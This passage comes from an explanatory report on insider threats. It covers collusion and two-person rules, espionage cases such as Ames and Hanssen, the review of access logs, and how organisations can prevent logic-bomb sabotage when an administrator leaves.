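Only 2 of the 12 conspiracies among insiders required a particular colleague's help. In most of the others, the insiders already had the access they needed and joined together for encouragement. For instance, two employees of a commercial nuclear power plant damaged fuel to draw attention to what they said were unsafe storage practices. Both had served in the nuclear Navy and passed thorough screening, including a psychological test. If insiders find partners when they don't need them, a rule that makes a partner necessary may lead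 some of them to look harder for one.

In 19 of the 32 crimes involving outsiders, the participants had known each other before anyone planned the crime. The insider made the first approach in 12 cases and the outsider in 9. In the other 11, the researchers could not tell who did.

Some insiders deceived their colleagues instead of working with them. A bank manager hid illegal transfers by borrowing tellers' terminals and identification numbers, and the tellers did not question him because he was the manager. Hoffman and colleagues rightly count him as a lone insider, but he would have defeated any two-person rule that relied on those identification numbers.

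None of the 12 insider conspiracies involved a partner who had joined under threat, though baggage handlers in a cocaine ring intimidated colleagues into keeping quiet. In the heists, however, Lafleur and colleagues identified 27 insiders, 11 of whom had acted under coercion. Another five had joined the organisation in order to rob it, four saw an opportunity after joining, four did not know they were helping, and only three had been recruited from the existing staff. Recruiting is risky for thieves because the person they approach may refuse and tell the police.

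Only one of the 23 heists, at a safe deposit centre in Knightsbridge, London, had more than one willing insider. They were the centre's owner and a customer who rented a box there. Most people would not call a customer an insider, so arguably none of the heists had two willing members of staff.

In the Northern Bank robbery in Belfast, the gang held the families of two bank employees hostage while the employees helped empty the vault. Requiring two people did not prevent the theft because the gang coerced both. A way to signal distress can help. During an attempted robbery of a Chase Manhattan bank, one manager alerted another in a disguised telephone conversation, and the second manager called the police.

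Bunn and Sagan report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. That is a strong reason to worry about insiders at nuclear sites, but it is not a measure of how often two of them worked together.

### Why fraudsters have partners and saboteurs rarely do

Many frauds need a second person. Someone has to pay a bribe, and a clerk who invents a supplier needs a bank account in another name. ACFE found corruption, which includes bribery and kickbacks, in 45% of its cases, and more than half of those had several perpetrators. Fraud also produces money to share with an accomplice, and a scheme that lasts a year gives the insider plenty of time to find one they trust.

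A saboteur can offer a partner very little. If a system administrator wants revenge for his dismissal, his former colleagues may not share his grievance, and they could lose their jobs for helping him. He can often do the damage alone in one night. Lone insiders committed two of the three acts of vandalism in the RAND collection, an arson and a computer virus. The third was the damage to the nuclear fuel, committed by the two men who shared a cause.

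Hoffman and colleagues also found that a third of the lone insiders acted out of emotional disturbance, frustration at work or some idiosyncratic motive, while nearly everyone with a partner wanted money. The researchers suggest that coworkers may not trust unstable people enough to join them, and that outsiders have no easy way to find them.

Saboteurs sometimes work together. American prosecutors, for example, charged the twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter over the destruction of government databases after they lost their jobs. The low rate of collusion in the CERT cases may also partly reflect weak controls. A saboteur who can delete everything with one password has no reason to ask for help, so we can't tell from these cases what he would do if he needed a second person's approval.

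### The Walker spy ring

John Walker, whose arrest led the US Navy to adopt two-person integrity for its cipher keys, began selling those keys to the Soviet Union in the late 1960s. He planned to retire from the Navy in the mid-1970s, which would end his access, so he recruited a friend, Jerry Whitworth, a Navy radioman who handled the same kind of material. By some accounts, Whitworth believed at first that the buyer was Israel.

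After retiring in 1976, Walker collected Whitworth's photographs, delivered them to the Soviets and paid Whitworth. He later recruited his brother Arthur, a retired naval officer who worked for a defence contractor, and his son Michael, a sailor on the aircraft carrier *Nimitz*. He pressed his daughter Laura, who had joined the Army, but she refused. The ring ended after Walker's former wife, Barbara, went to the FBI in 1984, not knowing that their son was involved. Hoffman and colleagues cite the Walker family as an example of spies who acted for money rather than out of sympathy with the Soviet Union.

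Four men took part in the Walker ring, but they would not necessarily have defeated a two-person rule. Walker wanted people who could replace the access he was losing, and the men worked in different places. Whitworth copied keys at his own posts, with no other member present. If the Navy had enforced a two-person rule there, he would have had to deceive or recruit the colleague who shared custody of the keys.

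The ring is more troubling as evidence of how often persuasion works, because three of the four people Walker approached agreed. He chose them because he knew them well, so a typical employee who approached a typical colleague would surely succeed less often. But an insider will not choose a colleague at random. Friends or relatives had recruited about one in six of the American spies in PERSEREC's count.

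### Ten people with keys

Suppose ten people hold keys to a vault, any two of them can open it together, and each has a 1% chance of being corrupt. These numbers are invented. If a single key were enough, the chance that at least one holder was corrupt, and so could rob the vault, would be:

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

With two keys required, a robbery needs at least two corrupt holders. If each person's honesty is independent of everyone else's, subtracting the chance of none and the chance of exactly one gives:

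1 − 0.99¹⁰ − (10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹) ≈ 0.4%

On these assumptions, the two-person rule makes the vault about 22 times safer if corrupt holders never recruit colleagues. The chance of exactly one corrupt holder is about 9.1%. If that person has a 10% chance of recruiting a colleague, the risk rises by about 0.9 percentage points. The total risk is then about 1.3%, and the rule makes the vault only about seven times safer.

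If a lone corrupt keyholder has more than about a 4.7% chance of persuading the other, persuasion adds more risk than the chance that both are corrupt by coincidence. No study gives the real figure for a workplace, so nobody can calculate the value of a particular two-person rule this precisely. But multiplying two small probabilities and treating the result as the risk is still a mistake, because it leaves out persuasion. Even without persuasion, the keyholders' honesty may not be independent, since a round of dismissals or a bad manager can turn several people against an employer at once.

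### Rotation and mandatory leave

Moving people between jobs breaks up established partnerships, and compulsory leave gives whoever fills in a chance to notice problems. ACFE groups the two policies together and reports that victims with either one had a median loss of $65,000, compared with $128,000 for those with neither, and discovered the fraud after a median of 8 months instead of 12.

The comparison covers all frauds, including those by one person, and does not show that rotation caused the difference. Only 27% of the victims had such a policy. It was more common in organisations with at least 100 employees (32%) than in smaller ones (8%), and the larger organisations were also more likely to have the other controls in the survey. Hoffman and colleagues thought that rotating supervisors would probably have prevented many of the insider conspiracies they studied, but they made that judgement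 after the event and did not test it.

An organisation can also rotate the pairings without changing people's jobs. If the system randomly picks one of the other nine keyholders for each opening, a corrupt keyholder with one accomplice has a one-in-nine chance of being paired with them. Over six openings, the chance of being paired at least once rises to about 51%. Random pairing therefore protects a vault that staff open twice a year much better than one they open every day.

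Rotation can increase the risk if it gives more people access. With 20 keyholders instead of 10, the chance that at least two are independently corrupt rises from 0.4% to 1.7%. The organisation should take away the old key whenever it issues a new one.

### Separate reporting lines

Two people who report to different managers are less likely to be close friends, and one manager cannot order both to cooperate. Pairing them should therefore help against the most common kind of conspiracy in the RAND study, which was between people who worked together. Managers or supervisors took part in 4 of those 12 conspiracies. One was a guard captain at an armoured-car company who processed his son's job application under a false name to hide the son's criminal record, so that the two could rob a vehicle.

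Separate reporting lines are probably a weaker safeguard against organised groups. A Software Engineering Institute (2012) report on organised crime describes 24 cases from the CERT collection. The insiders often worked in different parts of the organisation, and several cases involved management. Walker's recruits also had different superiors. An employer can ask whether two approvers are related or share an outside business, but it will not know about every friendship. None of these studies compares pairs from the same team with pairs from different teams, so the argument for separate reporting lines rests on individual cases and common sense.

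### Rewards for reporting an approach

Suppose a corrupt keyholder asks his nine colleagues one at a time, and each has a 2% chance of agreeing. If those who refuse say nothing, he has a 17% chance of finding a partner. If each colleague also has a 50% chance of reporting him, which ends the attempt, his chance falls below 4%, because someone will probably report him before he reaches a person who would agree. The threat of a report may also stop him from asking at all.

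The evidence for paying people to report is limited. In ACFE's survey, the 14% of victims that offered rewards to whistleblowers had a median loss of $100,000 and found the fraud after 8 months, compared with $108,000 and 12 months for the rest. Those rewards were for reporting fraud in general, and the survey does not separate out rewards for reporting recruitment attempts. A reward also gives people a reason to invent or exaggerate a recruitment attempt, so the employer has to check each report before acting on it.

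Family loyalty may also keep people from reporting an attempt to recruit them. Laura Walker refused to join her father's spy ring, but the FBI did not learn of it until years later.

People who have joined a conspiracy may also want a way out. In 1984 Whitworth wrote anonymously to the FBI, offering to expose his spy ring in return for immunity, but he broke off contact before agents could identify him. An organisation can tell staff in advance how it will treat someone who comes forward early, though only prosecutors can promise immunity.

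## Reviewing access logs

An audit log can show misuse that permissions and approvals let through, but only if someone reads the log and recognises the misuse. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI both used their employers' computers to collect secrets for Moscow. Investigators identified each of them with the help of information from the Russian side, not by reading logs.

### Aldrich Ames at the CIA

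Ames's job included monitoring the recruitment of Soviet officials. In April 1985 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered to sell what he knew. Over the next nine years he betrayed more than 30 people spying for Western services, according to *A Review of FBI Security Programs* (2002) by the Webster Commission, a panel set up after Hanssen's arrest. The Senate Intelligence Committee, which examined the case in 1994, put his payments at about $2.5 million.

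At first Ames hardly needed a computer, because he could carry paper messages out of the building in plastic bags. Later he also used CIA terminals with floppy disk drives, which the CIA Inspector General called "a serious system vulnerability". The Inspector General, quoted by the Webster Commission, found that the agency took no specific precautions to limit Ames's computer access within his official duties. The agency once widened that access although managers had expressed concern about his trustworthiness. Ames was surprised to log in and find that he could read about double-agent cases, which he had no established need to see.

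A log review would have helped detect only part of Ames's spying. Reading about Soviet sources was his job in 1985, so log entries showing it would have looked normal. But a reviewer who knew his duties could have asked why he was opening the double-agent files.

Other records implicated Ames for years before anyone compared them. The CIA had let him meet a Soviet diplomat, supposedly to recruit him, and expected a report on each meeting. Ames stopped filing the reports, and nobody made him explain why. His bank records showed large cash deposits on the same day as some meetings or soon after, a pattern that CIA investigators noticed only in 1992.

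Even then, investigators were slow to name Ames. A joint CIA and FBI team had compelling evidence against him, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance in Deterring, Detecting and Investigating* (2003). But the team's final report, in March 1993, listed him only as one of 40 CIA employees who had had access to the lost operations. The Los Angeles Times' *Russian Informant Credited With Unmasking CIA Spy* (1994) reports that information from a former Communist intelligence officer let the FBI focus on him that May. Agents searched his office in June and found 144 classified documents, most of them unrelated to his work on the drug trade. They arrested him in February 1994.

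The Senate committee recommended 23 changes at the CIA, including altering its computers so that staff could not copy information to portable disks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Blasts CIA Over Ames Case* (1994). That would have made it harder for Ames to copy files, but he could still have read them and remembered the names.

### Robert Hanssen's searches at the FBI

Hanssen joined the FBI in 1976 and spent most of his career working against Soviet intelligence. He spied for Moscow from 1979 to 1981, from 1985 to 1991 and from 1999 until his arrest in 2001. He handed over about 6,000 pages and 26 computer disks and received about $600,000 in cash and diamonds. At least three of the people he betrayed were executed.

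In his last period of spying, Robert Hanssen took most of his material from the Automated Case Support system (ACS), which the FBI had used for its case files since 1995. The Webster Commission found that he used only his ordinary access rights, and he does not appear to have had administrator access to ACS or to have hacked into any of its files. He told the commission, "Any clerk in the Bureau could come up with stuff on that system." As a supervisor from headquarters, he could also open cases that field offices had restricted to their own staff. About 500 of the documents he opened should have had tighter restrictions, but many employees did not know how to apply them, or even that they existed. When a document was properly closed to him, he could often still learn a good deal from its summary, which remained open.

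He also used ACS to find out whether the FBI suspected him. He searched for his own name in several spellings, his home address, the places where he left packages for the Russians, and "dead drop", the term for such places. He looked up the code names of espionage investigations and the names of agents who worked on them. More than 20 of his searches were about the Clinton family.

In the spring of 1999 he came across documents on ACS about the FBI's search for a Russian spy, which was in fact a search for him. FBI staff had uploaded many of them by mistake. Within a day he had worked out the name of the FBI's suspect, an innocent CIA officer, and decided to warn the Russians about the investigation.

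ACS recorded all this activity, but the FBI reviewed a person's log only after someone had accused that person of wrongdoing, and nobody had accused Hanssen. He was working unsupervised at the State Department, where his duties took a few hours a day. After his arrest, FBI staff used the logs to identify thousands of files that he had downloaded, or had displayed long enough to read or print, but they could not tell how many he had passed on.

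The logs of the FBI's Automated Case Support system could not have exposed Robert Hanssen's earlier spying. In New York he read Soviet espionage files in an unmonitored file room, and for years he photocopied documents and walked out with them. A diligent reviewer of the logs might have caught him a few years sooner, but he had already done most of the damage by then.

### The file from Moscow

Until late 2000, the FBI suspected the wrong man, a CIA officer. It was so sure that the spy worked for the CIA that it never opened even a preliminary inquiry into any of its own employees. Several senior FBI managers doubted that the officer was guilty, but the FBI still sent the Justice Department a 70-page report on him and asked whether prosecutors could charge him.

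The DOJ Office of the Inspector General says only that the FBI then "received information" identifying Hanssen. Journalists and former officials have since given the details. The FBI paid a former Russian intelligence officer about $7 million for the KGB's file on its source, whose name the KGB did not know. The file included a recording of a 1986 telephone call. Agents expected to hear the CIA officer, but one of them recognised Hanssen's voice. The file also came with a plastic bag the spy had used to wrap documents, and the FBI found Hanssen's fingerprints on the bag.

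The FBI offered Hanssen a post at headquarters so that it could watch him more easily. Agents arrested him on 18 February 2001, after he had left a package for the Russians in a park. He was identified about 21 years after his first harmful act.

### An unread log, again

Senser (2002), then the FBI's head of security, told senators about new procedures for auditing computer use. He also told Time that he had installed safeguards to detect searches like Hanssen's, giving the example of someone searching for their own name and "dead drop".

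A year later the inspector general found that the FBI still relied on each case's lead agents to check who had opened the case file, and that these agents received no immediate notice of unauthorised attempts. The FBI did not want to spend money on ACS because it planned to replace the system. It abandoned the replacement in January 2005 and began another, due in 2009.

In July 2004 the FBI hired Leandro Aragoncillo, a former Marine who had worked in the Vice President's office, as an intelligence analyst in New Jersey. By September he was searching ACS for information about the Philippines, where he was born, and he passed documents to current and former Philippine officials. On 5 November a colleague walked past his desk and saw the words "Philippines" and "corruption" highlighted on his screen. She knew his group worked on terrorism, and she told the security officer the same day, citing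 the Hanssen case as a reason for caution.

The security officer did not check the log. He reasoned that Aragoncillo was unlikely to read improper material on a screen that faced the room, and that he had probably seen more sensitive things at the White House. Instead, the officer walked through the office a couple of times and saw nothing unusual.

In March 2005 immigration officials asked the FBI why Aragoncillo was intervening in the case of a former Philippine police official. Staff in New Jersey suspected that he might be misusing databases, but believed they needed permission from headquarters to run an audit. Headquarters treated the matter as ordinary misconduct. In early July someone finally audited a month of his activity and found searches that had nothing to do with his job, including regular searches for his own name. A second audit found that he had downloaded or printed 106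 documents unrelated to his duties. The FBI opened an espionage investigation within a week of the first results. He later pleaded guilty and received a ten-year prison sentence.

The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2007) describes the case and credits the FBI with considerable improvements, including new monitoring whose details are secret. But authorised users could still open cases improperly on ACS, and training remained inadequate. The FBI also did not collect unfavourable information about its employees in one place, so nobody connected the colleague's report with the immigration inquiry for three months, although the same security officer knew of both. Route Fifty's *Audit* (2007) reported that congressional auditors had found weaknesses in an FBI network, including in the logging and monitoring of security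 events.

### Why logs go unread

Most organisations produce far more log entries than people can read. Suppose 10,000 employees each generate 200 entries a day. At ten seconds per entry, reviewing one day's 2 million entries would take about 5,600 hours, or a full working day for roughly 700 people. Software can pick out entries for a person to examine, but someone has to specify what it should flag.

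Often nobody is responsible for reviewing access logs. The FBI had spread responsibility for security over eight headquarters divisions and 56 field offices, and the Webster Commission found that some systems lacked the resources for their required audits. Security work also did little for an agent's career at the FBI. In New Jersey, the staff who wanted an audit were unsure whether they were allowed to run one.

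A reviewer also needs a rule for what counts as suspicious. The simplest is that people should open only what their work requires, but a reviewer can't apply it if the organisation does not know who is working on what. When the Soviets arrested two of the FBI's best sources in the mid-1980s, a task force tried to find out which employees had known about them. Poor document controls made that impossible, so the FBI investigated nobody, yet the task force reported that there was no evidence of a Soviet spy in the FBI.

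Loose permissions make the rule even harder to apply. In October 2001 the FBI's leaders removed many restrictions on ACS because they had hampered the investigation of the September 11 attacks. The leaders gave staff less than a day to ask for exceptions and hardly consulted the FBI's security branch. The decision may have been right, since agents hunting terrorists needed those files. But when thousands of people are allowed to open a file, a reviewer learns very little from a log entry showing that one of them did.

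Reviewers tend to believe colleagues, too. While Hanssen was at the State Department, FBI technicians found a password-cracking program on his computer. He said he had needed it to install a colour printer, and the FBI accepted this and recorded nothing in his personnel or security file. Ten years earlier, in 1990, his brother-in-law, also an FBI agent, had told a supervisor about $5,000 in unexplained cash in Hanssen's dresser, and the supervisor had dismissed the report. Like the security officer in New Jersey, these people were judging a man they thought they knew. A reviewer from another office, who sees only an account number and a list of searches, has less reason to assume an innocent explanation.

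An access log can also miss activity when users distrust the system and keep their work off it. Many FBI agents thought ACS was insecure and refused to put their most sensitive files on it, which protected some sources from Hanssen. But some units built private databases instead, and the FBI's security staff did not supervise those.

### When the reviewer is the thief

Peter Williams, an Australian, was general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris that makes hacking tools for the United States and its allies. In October 2025 he pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets. According to the court papers, he stole at least eight components of such tools over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. The broker agreed in contracts to pay him up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and he received about $1.3 million. His "super-user" access to Trenchant's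 secure network let him see its activity and logs, and he carried the tools out on a portable drive.

In October 2024 Trenchant learned that one of its products had leaked, and it put Williams in charge of the internal investigation. He could influence which logs his staff examined and how they read them, so he could mislead the company without altering any. The investigation ruled out an outside break-in and drew attention to a former employee who had connected an isolated device to the internet. Prosecutors said Williams kept selling while the FBI was investigating and let another employee take the blame. He confessed when agents confronted him in August 2025. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to more than seven years in prison.

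Since October 2003 the FBI has barred employees from any espionage investigation in which they are suspects, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. That rule would not have removed Williams from the inquiry, because nobody suspected him when it began. A company needs to exclude everyone who could have taken the missing material, whether or not it suspects them. At a small company, this may exclude everyone who understands the material, including the boss, and the company will then have to bring in outside investigators who report to its owners or parent company.

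Routine reviews need the same protection. Someone else should read each reviewer's own logs, and the system should record which logs a reviewer opens. Otherwise a dishonest reviewer can use the job to learn whether anyone is investigating him, as Hanssen did with ACS.

### How much a random sample catches

An organisation that cannot read the whole log can read a random part of it. Suppose reviewers examine a fraction *f* of all entries, and an insider's misuse produces *n* of them. The chance that the sample misses any one improper entry is 1 − *f*, and the chance that it misses all of them is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

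1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Improper entries | 0.1% reviewed | 1% reviewed | 10% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% | over 99% |

Reviewing a random 1% of entries will catch at least one of 300 improper searches about 95% of the time, but a single improper change only 1% of the time. Sampling therefore works against an insider like Hanssen, who made thousands of searches, but is almost useless against someone who needs to act only once. For a rare and dangerous action, such as changing who may approve payments, the organisation should review every instance, preferably before it takes effect.

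The formula applies when reviewers choose entries at random, each with the same chance of selection regardless of the others. If they instead pick 1% of employees and read everything those people did, an insider has a 1% chance of selection whether he made one improper search or 300. If they always review Monday's log, an insider who learns this can make his improper searches on other days.

It also assumes that the reviewer recognises an improper entry. If she recognises only one in five, the effective sampling rate falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of catching at least one of the 300 searches from 95% to 45%. This is a serious problem with spies who work in counterintelligence, since one search by Hanssen for a Russian case would have looked like part of his job. When a sampled entry looks odd, or the reviewer cannot judge it alone, she should read what the same person did before and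 after it.

Even when sampling catches an insider, it takes time. If reviewers check 1% of log entries, the first improper one they see will be, on average, the insider's hundredth. Someone who makes 300 improper searches a year will have been doing so for about four months by then, and may already have sold what he found.

### Checks that would have flagged Hanssen

A targeted check searches the whole log for one kind of entry. The inspector general recommended a program to detect staff using FBI systems to learn whether they were under investigation, as well as immediate notice of unauthorised access to sensitive cases. The Webster Commission thought any of several searches by Hanssen might have alerted an auditor.

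| Check | What it would have found | Why an honest employee might trigger it |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for the user's own name or address | Repeated searches, with several spellings | Curiosity, or looking for a report they had written |
| Espionage terms and code names, searched by people not assigned to those cases | "Dead drop", "espionage" and the code names of investigations | Research for a related case |
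| Files opened outside a person's assigned work | The search for the Russian spy, and an investigation of another suspect | Covering for a colleague, or an out-of-date list of assignments |
| Searches for public figures | More than 20 on the Clinton family | Curiosity, which is still misuse but rarely espionage |

The first check takes the least work, because it needs only a list of employees and their addresses, and it would probably have worked best. The inspector general thought that Hanssen would have struggled to explain his repeated searches for himself and for the places where he left packages. The FBI did not know where those places were, so it could not have searched the log for them in advance, but an auditor who had noticed his name would have found them next to it.

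Four years after Hanssen's arrest, Aragoncillo also searched regularly for his own name, so a check for users who do this should have flagged both men. Aragoncillo's case is the better evidence for the check, because it is easy to design one for a spy whose methods are already known.

Spies who know that access logs are reviewed may avoid leaving evidence in them. Hanssen said that if the FBI had been monitoring computer use, he probably would not have made the kind of queries he did. He had an interest in blaming the FBI's security, but the claim is plausible. Monitoring would still have been useful, because without those searches he would not have known whether the FBI was watching his hiding places or found the investigation that he tried to warn the Russians about.

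## Preventing logic bombs and other sabotage

A logic bomb may go off weeks after the saboteur who planted it has left the organisation. Logs can then help identify the saboteur, but managers have to act earlier to prevent the damage. In most known cases, a dismissal, demotion or quarrel gave them an obvious time to act.

### The saboteurs in the 2005 study

In the Insider Threat Study's 2005 report on sabotage, Kowalski and colleagues examined 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002 in which an insider mainly wanted to harm an organisation or a particular person. Of the victims, 63% were in information technology and telecommunications, and 16% were government bodies. Like the rest of the CERT collection, the sample does not include cases that victims kept secret.

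Technical staff made up 86% of the insiders. System administrators were the largest group (38%), followed by programmers (21%). Of all the insiders, 59% had already left their jobs when they attacked. Employers had fired about half of these former staff, but 38% had resigned, so a security procedure that covers only dismissals would miss many of them.

A specific event or series of events triggered the attack in 92% of cases. The most common were losing a job (47%), a dispute with a current or former employer (20%) and a demotion or transfer (13%). Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of cases. Exceptions included a well-respected employee who cut cables and reformatted disks on his own project to hide that he was missing deadlines.

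Employers had given 57% of the insiders administrator rights when they hired them, and another 33% some other privileged access. By the time of the attack, only 43% still had authorised access. Another 26% could still get in because their employers had neglected to disable their access. The other 31% got in even though their employers had disabled it.

A third of the insiders used a colleague's username and password, and 20% used an account they had secretly created. Others used shared accounts, including those for administrators (15%). The insiders carried out 56% of the attacks entirely through remote access, and 58% outside normal working hours.

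Victims usually noticed the sabotage because something had stopped working or looked wrong. People outside the security staff detected 71% of the incidents, and customers sometimes found the damage first. Investigators then used system logs to identify the insider in 70% of cases, although 76% of the insiders had tried to hide who they were or what they had done.

Losses ranged from $500 to "tens of millions of dollars", but the largest group of victims, 42%, lost $20,000 or less. The threat of punishment probably did little to deter the insiders, since 85% had not considered how severe the consequences might be.

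### CERT's model of how sabotage develops

Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008), in *The “Big Picture” of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, looked for a common sequence in the 30 cases with the fullest files. It starts when an employee gets used to some freedom or status, such as running the network as he likes. The more his managers allow, the more he expects. Then a new supervisor enforces the rules, or the company pays a smaller bonus or promotes someone else.

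An insider's disappointment shows in arguments, absences or poor work. Managers may respond with a reprimand or a restriction, which brings some people into line and makes others angrier. The insider then prepares in secret, for example by creating an extra account, spoiling the backups or planting a destructive program. If nobody notices, he can add more hidden ways in, which make his later preparations harder to detect. The attack often follows dismissal or demotion.

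In the 30 cases, 75% of the insiders had created a route into the system that the employer did not know about. A route can also become hidden by accident. For example, a manager might give a programmer the administrator password, make no record of it, and then leave the company. Moore and colleagues point out that a logic bomb is a hidden route too, because it lets the insider act on the network after the company has closed all his accounts.

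They also describe a "trust trap". Managers who trust their staff monitor them less and so discover fewer problems, which seems to justify their trust.

The model is more useful for deciding when to take precautions than for predicting who will attack, because many disappointed employees do no harm. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the case files rarely showed whether a countermeasure worked. Their recommendations are based on expert opinion and their analysis of what went wrong.

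### Six logic bombs

| Insider and employer | Motive | Trigger | Damage | Discovery | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timothy Lloyd, Omega Engineering | Lost status, then dismissal in July 1996 | A date three weeks after he left | Loss of the programs that ran a factory; over $10 million and 80 jobs | The server failed, and specialists found the code in what remained on it | 41 months |
| Roger Duronio, UBS PaineWebber | A disappointing bonus, and a bet on the share price | A date ten days after he resigned in February 2002 | More than 1,000 computers disabled; $3.1 million in repairs | The computers failed; logs led to his home, where agents found the code | 97 months |
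| Rajendrasinh Makwana, Fannie Mae | Dismissal in October 2008 | A date three months later | None, but the code could have wiped about 4,000 servers | A colleague found it by chance after five days | 41 months |
| Yung-Hsun Lin, Medco | Fear of layoffs in 2003 | His birthday | None, but the code could have wiped about 70 servers | A colleague found it while investigating a fault | 30 months |
| David Tinley, Siemens | Paid repair work, according to prosecutors | Dates he had chosen | Spreadsheets that repeatedly failed | Colleagues opened the files while he was away | 6 months |
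| Davis Lu, Eaton | Demotion in 2018 | The disabling of his account | Crashes, deleted files and a lockout of other staff | Staff traced the malicious code to him | 4 years |

Lloyd had run the computer network at Omega's New Jersey factory. Kowalski and colleagues open their report with an anonymized case that is almost certainly his. The administrator in that case moved the factory's essential software onto a single server and intimidated a coworker into giving him the only backup tapes. When the logic bomb deleted the software, the company had no other copy.

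Duronio was a system administrator at a brokerage owned by UBS. Before his logic bomb went off, he spent more than $20,000 on options that would pay out if UBS shares fell. The bomb disabled brokers' computers around the country, but the share price held up and he lost his money.

Fannie Mae, an American mortgage company, told Makwana early one afternoon that it was ending his contract, but did not close his access until that night. In between, he hid the destructive code in a legitimate program. At Medco, which manages prescriptions, Lin put several databases at risk, including one that warned pharmacists about dangerous drug combinations. Lin's first attempt failed because of a mistake in the code. He corrected it and set it to run on his next birthday, although he had by then survived the layoffs he feared. An employer therefore can't assume that the risk of sabotage has passed when a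 dispute ends.

Tinley, a contractor, built spreadsheets that Siemens used to manage orders. When they failed, Siemens called him in to fix them. In 2016 he had to give staff his password while he was out of town, and they found the logic bombs in the spreadsheets. His lawyer said he had been protecting his own work.

PC Gamer's *Disgruntled coder who admitted to deploying a malware kill switch* reports that Lu, a software developer, lost rank in a company reorganisation and then began to sabotage systems. On 9 September 2019, his employer put him on leave and asked for his laptop. The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) reports that a "kill switch" locked out other employees when the company disabled his account. It adds that a local news site had identified the employer as Eaton, a power management company.

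A jury convicted Lu in March 2025, and a judge sentenced him that August. The Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced* puts the losses at hundreds of thousands of dollars, while his lawyers had argued they were below $5,000.

These six cases became public because the code ran or a colleague came across it. Nobody knows how many other logic bombs have failed unnoticed or remain untriggered on old servers.

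### The Akhter brothers

Twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter did not use a logic bomb. They worked for Opexus, a Washington company that provides software to more than 45 federal agencies and hosts data for some of them. Opexus fired them both in an online meeting on 18 February 2025.

The company had discovered that Sohaib had a criminal conviction, according to the Justice Department's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man on Charges Relating to the Deletion*. Both brothers had pleaded guilty to computer crimes in 2015. Sims reports in *Two brothers deleted 96 federal databases after being fired* that Opexus's background checks had missed this.

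Opexus locked Sohaib out but forgot about Muneeb. Within minutes, Muneeb was blocking other users from changing the databases and then deleting the databases himself. He deleted about 96 in all, over 56 minutes according to Information Age's *Double trouble* and several hours according to the Justice Department. The databases held government information, including case files and records of freedom-of-information requests. Sims says Muneeb also asked an AI chatbot how to clear the system logs.

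Muneeb pleaded guilty in April 2026 to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, but later tried to withdraw the plea. In May a jury convicted Sohaib of conspiracy to commit computer fraud, trafficking in passwords and illegally possessing a firearm. Sohaib's sentencing was due on 9 September. The Justice Department's case page *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*, updated in July, lists a sentencing hearing for 16 December 2026, but not which brother it is for.

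### Securing the backups first

Suppose a firm decides on Monday to dismiss Marcus, its administrator, on Friday. It should start with the backups, because they limit the damage from anything it overlooks later in the week.

Someone other than Marcus needs to find out what copies exist, restore one to check that it works, and put at least one where he can't reach or delete it. That copy might be on a disk in a bank's safe or in an online account that another company manages. No administrator should be able to destroy every copy alone. Kowalski and colleagues describe insiders who deleted or stole backups, and one whose job was making backups, so he knew that the data he deleted had none. Another insider pressured a human resources manager into giving him the only backup tape, although the manager was helping to arrange his dismissal.

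A protected copy would have spared Omega most of its losses and allowed Opexus to recover whatever it had stored before the brothers' dismissal. UBS PaineWebber would still have had to restore more than 1,000 computers.

The firm should keep several older backup copies as well, since a recent one may contain the logic bomb. In one of the 2005 cases, outside consultants spent five days restoring three servers after an administrator's code had wiped them. Two days later the servers lost their files again. On their second visit the consultants found a destructive program set to run every Wednesday at 3 a.m.

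### Re-reading recent changes

The firm then needs a second engineer to read what Marcus has changed. She should start with programs that run automatically, especially those that run on many machines or control the backups. She should also look for code that refers to his account or a future date, and for files that only he can open. Kowalski and colleagues recommend securely storing a trusted record of how each machine should be set up and comparing the machine with it. Without such a record, she will have trouble telling what was added recently.

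The engineer should review changes from at least the start of the dispute, not just the past week, and go back further for the few systems whose loss could close the business. Lu was demoted in the year before Eaton put him on leave, and Lin's code sat on Medco's servers for more than a year. Another insider altered his employer's main product so that it would begin corrupting customers' transmissions more than six months after he left. If the firm has always required a second person to review code, the engineer can concentrate on changes that bypassed that review.

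She could also make an isolated copy of an important system, disable Marcus's account on the copy and move its clock forward. This kind of test might have exposed Lu's kill switch and several of the date-triggered bombs before they did any harm. The test would miss any trigger she didn't think of, and many firms can't copy their largest systems in a week.

Reading the code carefully offered the best chance of stopping most of the six logic bombs. Colleagues at Fannie Mae and Medco recognised the malicious code as soon as they saw it, even though they weren't looking for sabotage. At Siemens, staff needed Tinley's password before they could read the code, so a company should insist that its own employees can open and read everything a contractor builds for it.

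### Finding the accounts that outlast an employee

Marcus's own login is the easiest account to find. The firm also has to look for:

- **remote access**, including permissions in the firewall that remain after it disables his login;
- **shared passwords**, such as those for administrators, databases and the voicemail system;
- **accounts with no real user**, including any he created in a colleague's name;
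- **colleagues' passwords** that he may know;
- **open connections** from his home or another machine.

Insiders in the 2005 study used all of these. One had created remote-access accounts in the names of his supervisor, the chief financial officer and a vice president without telling them. After his dismissal, he used the accounts for two weeks before he attacked. A firm can find such accounts by asking each supposed owner to confirm that the account is theirs. Another employer disabled a software engineer's access just before firing him, but he had left a connection open from home earlier that week. He used it to delete files, which stopped a factory for more than four hours.

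Organisations often forget to change shared passwords when someone leaves. In the 26 cases with information on this, 65% of the victims had not changed them. The firm should also tell Marcus's colleagues that he has gone. A cancer research centre cancelled a dismissed administrator's access card, but another employee assumed that the card was faulty and let him into the building. He deleted 18 months of research data.

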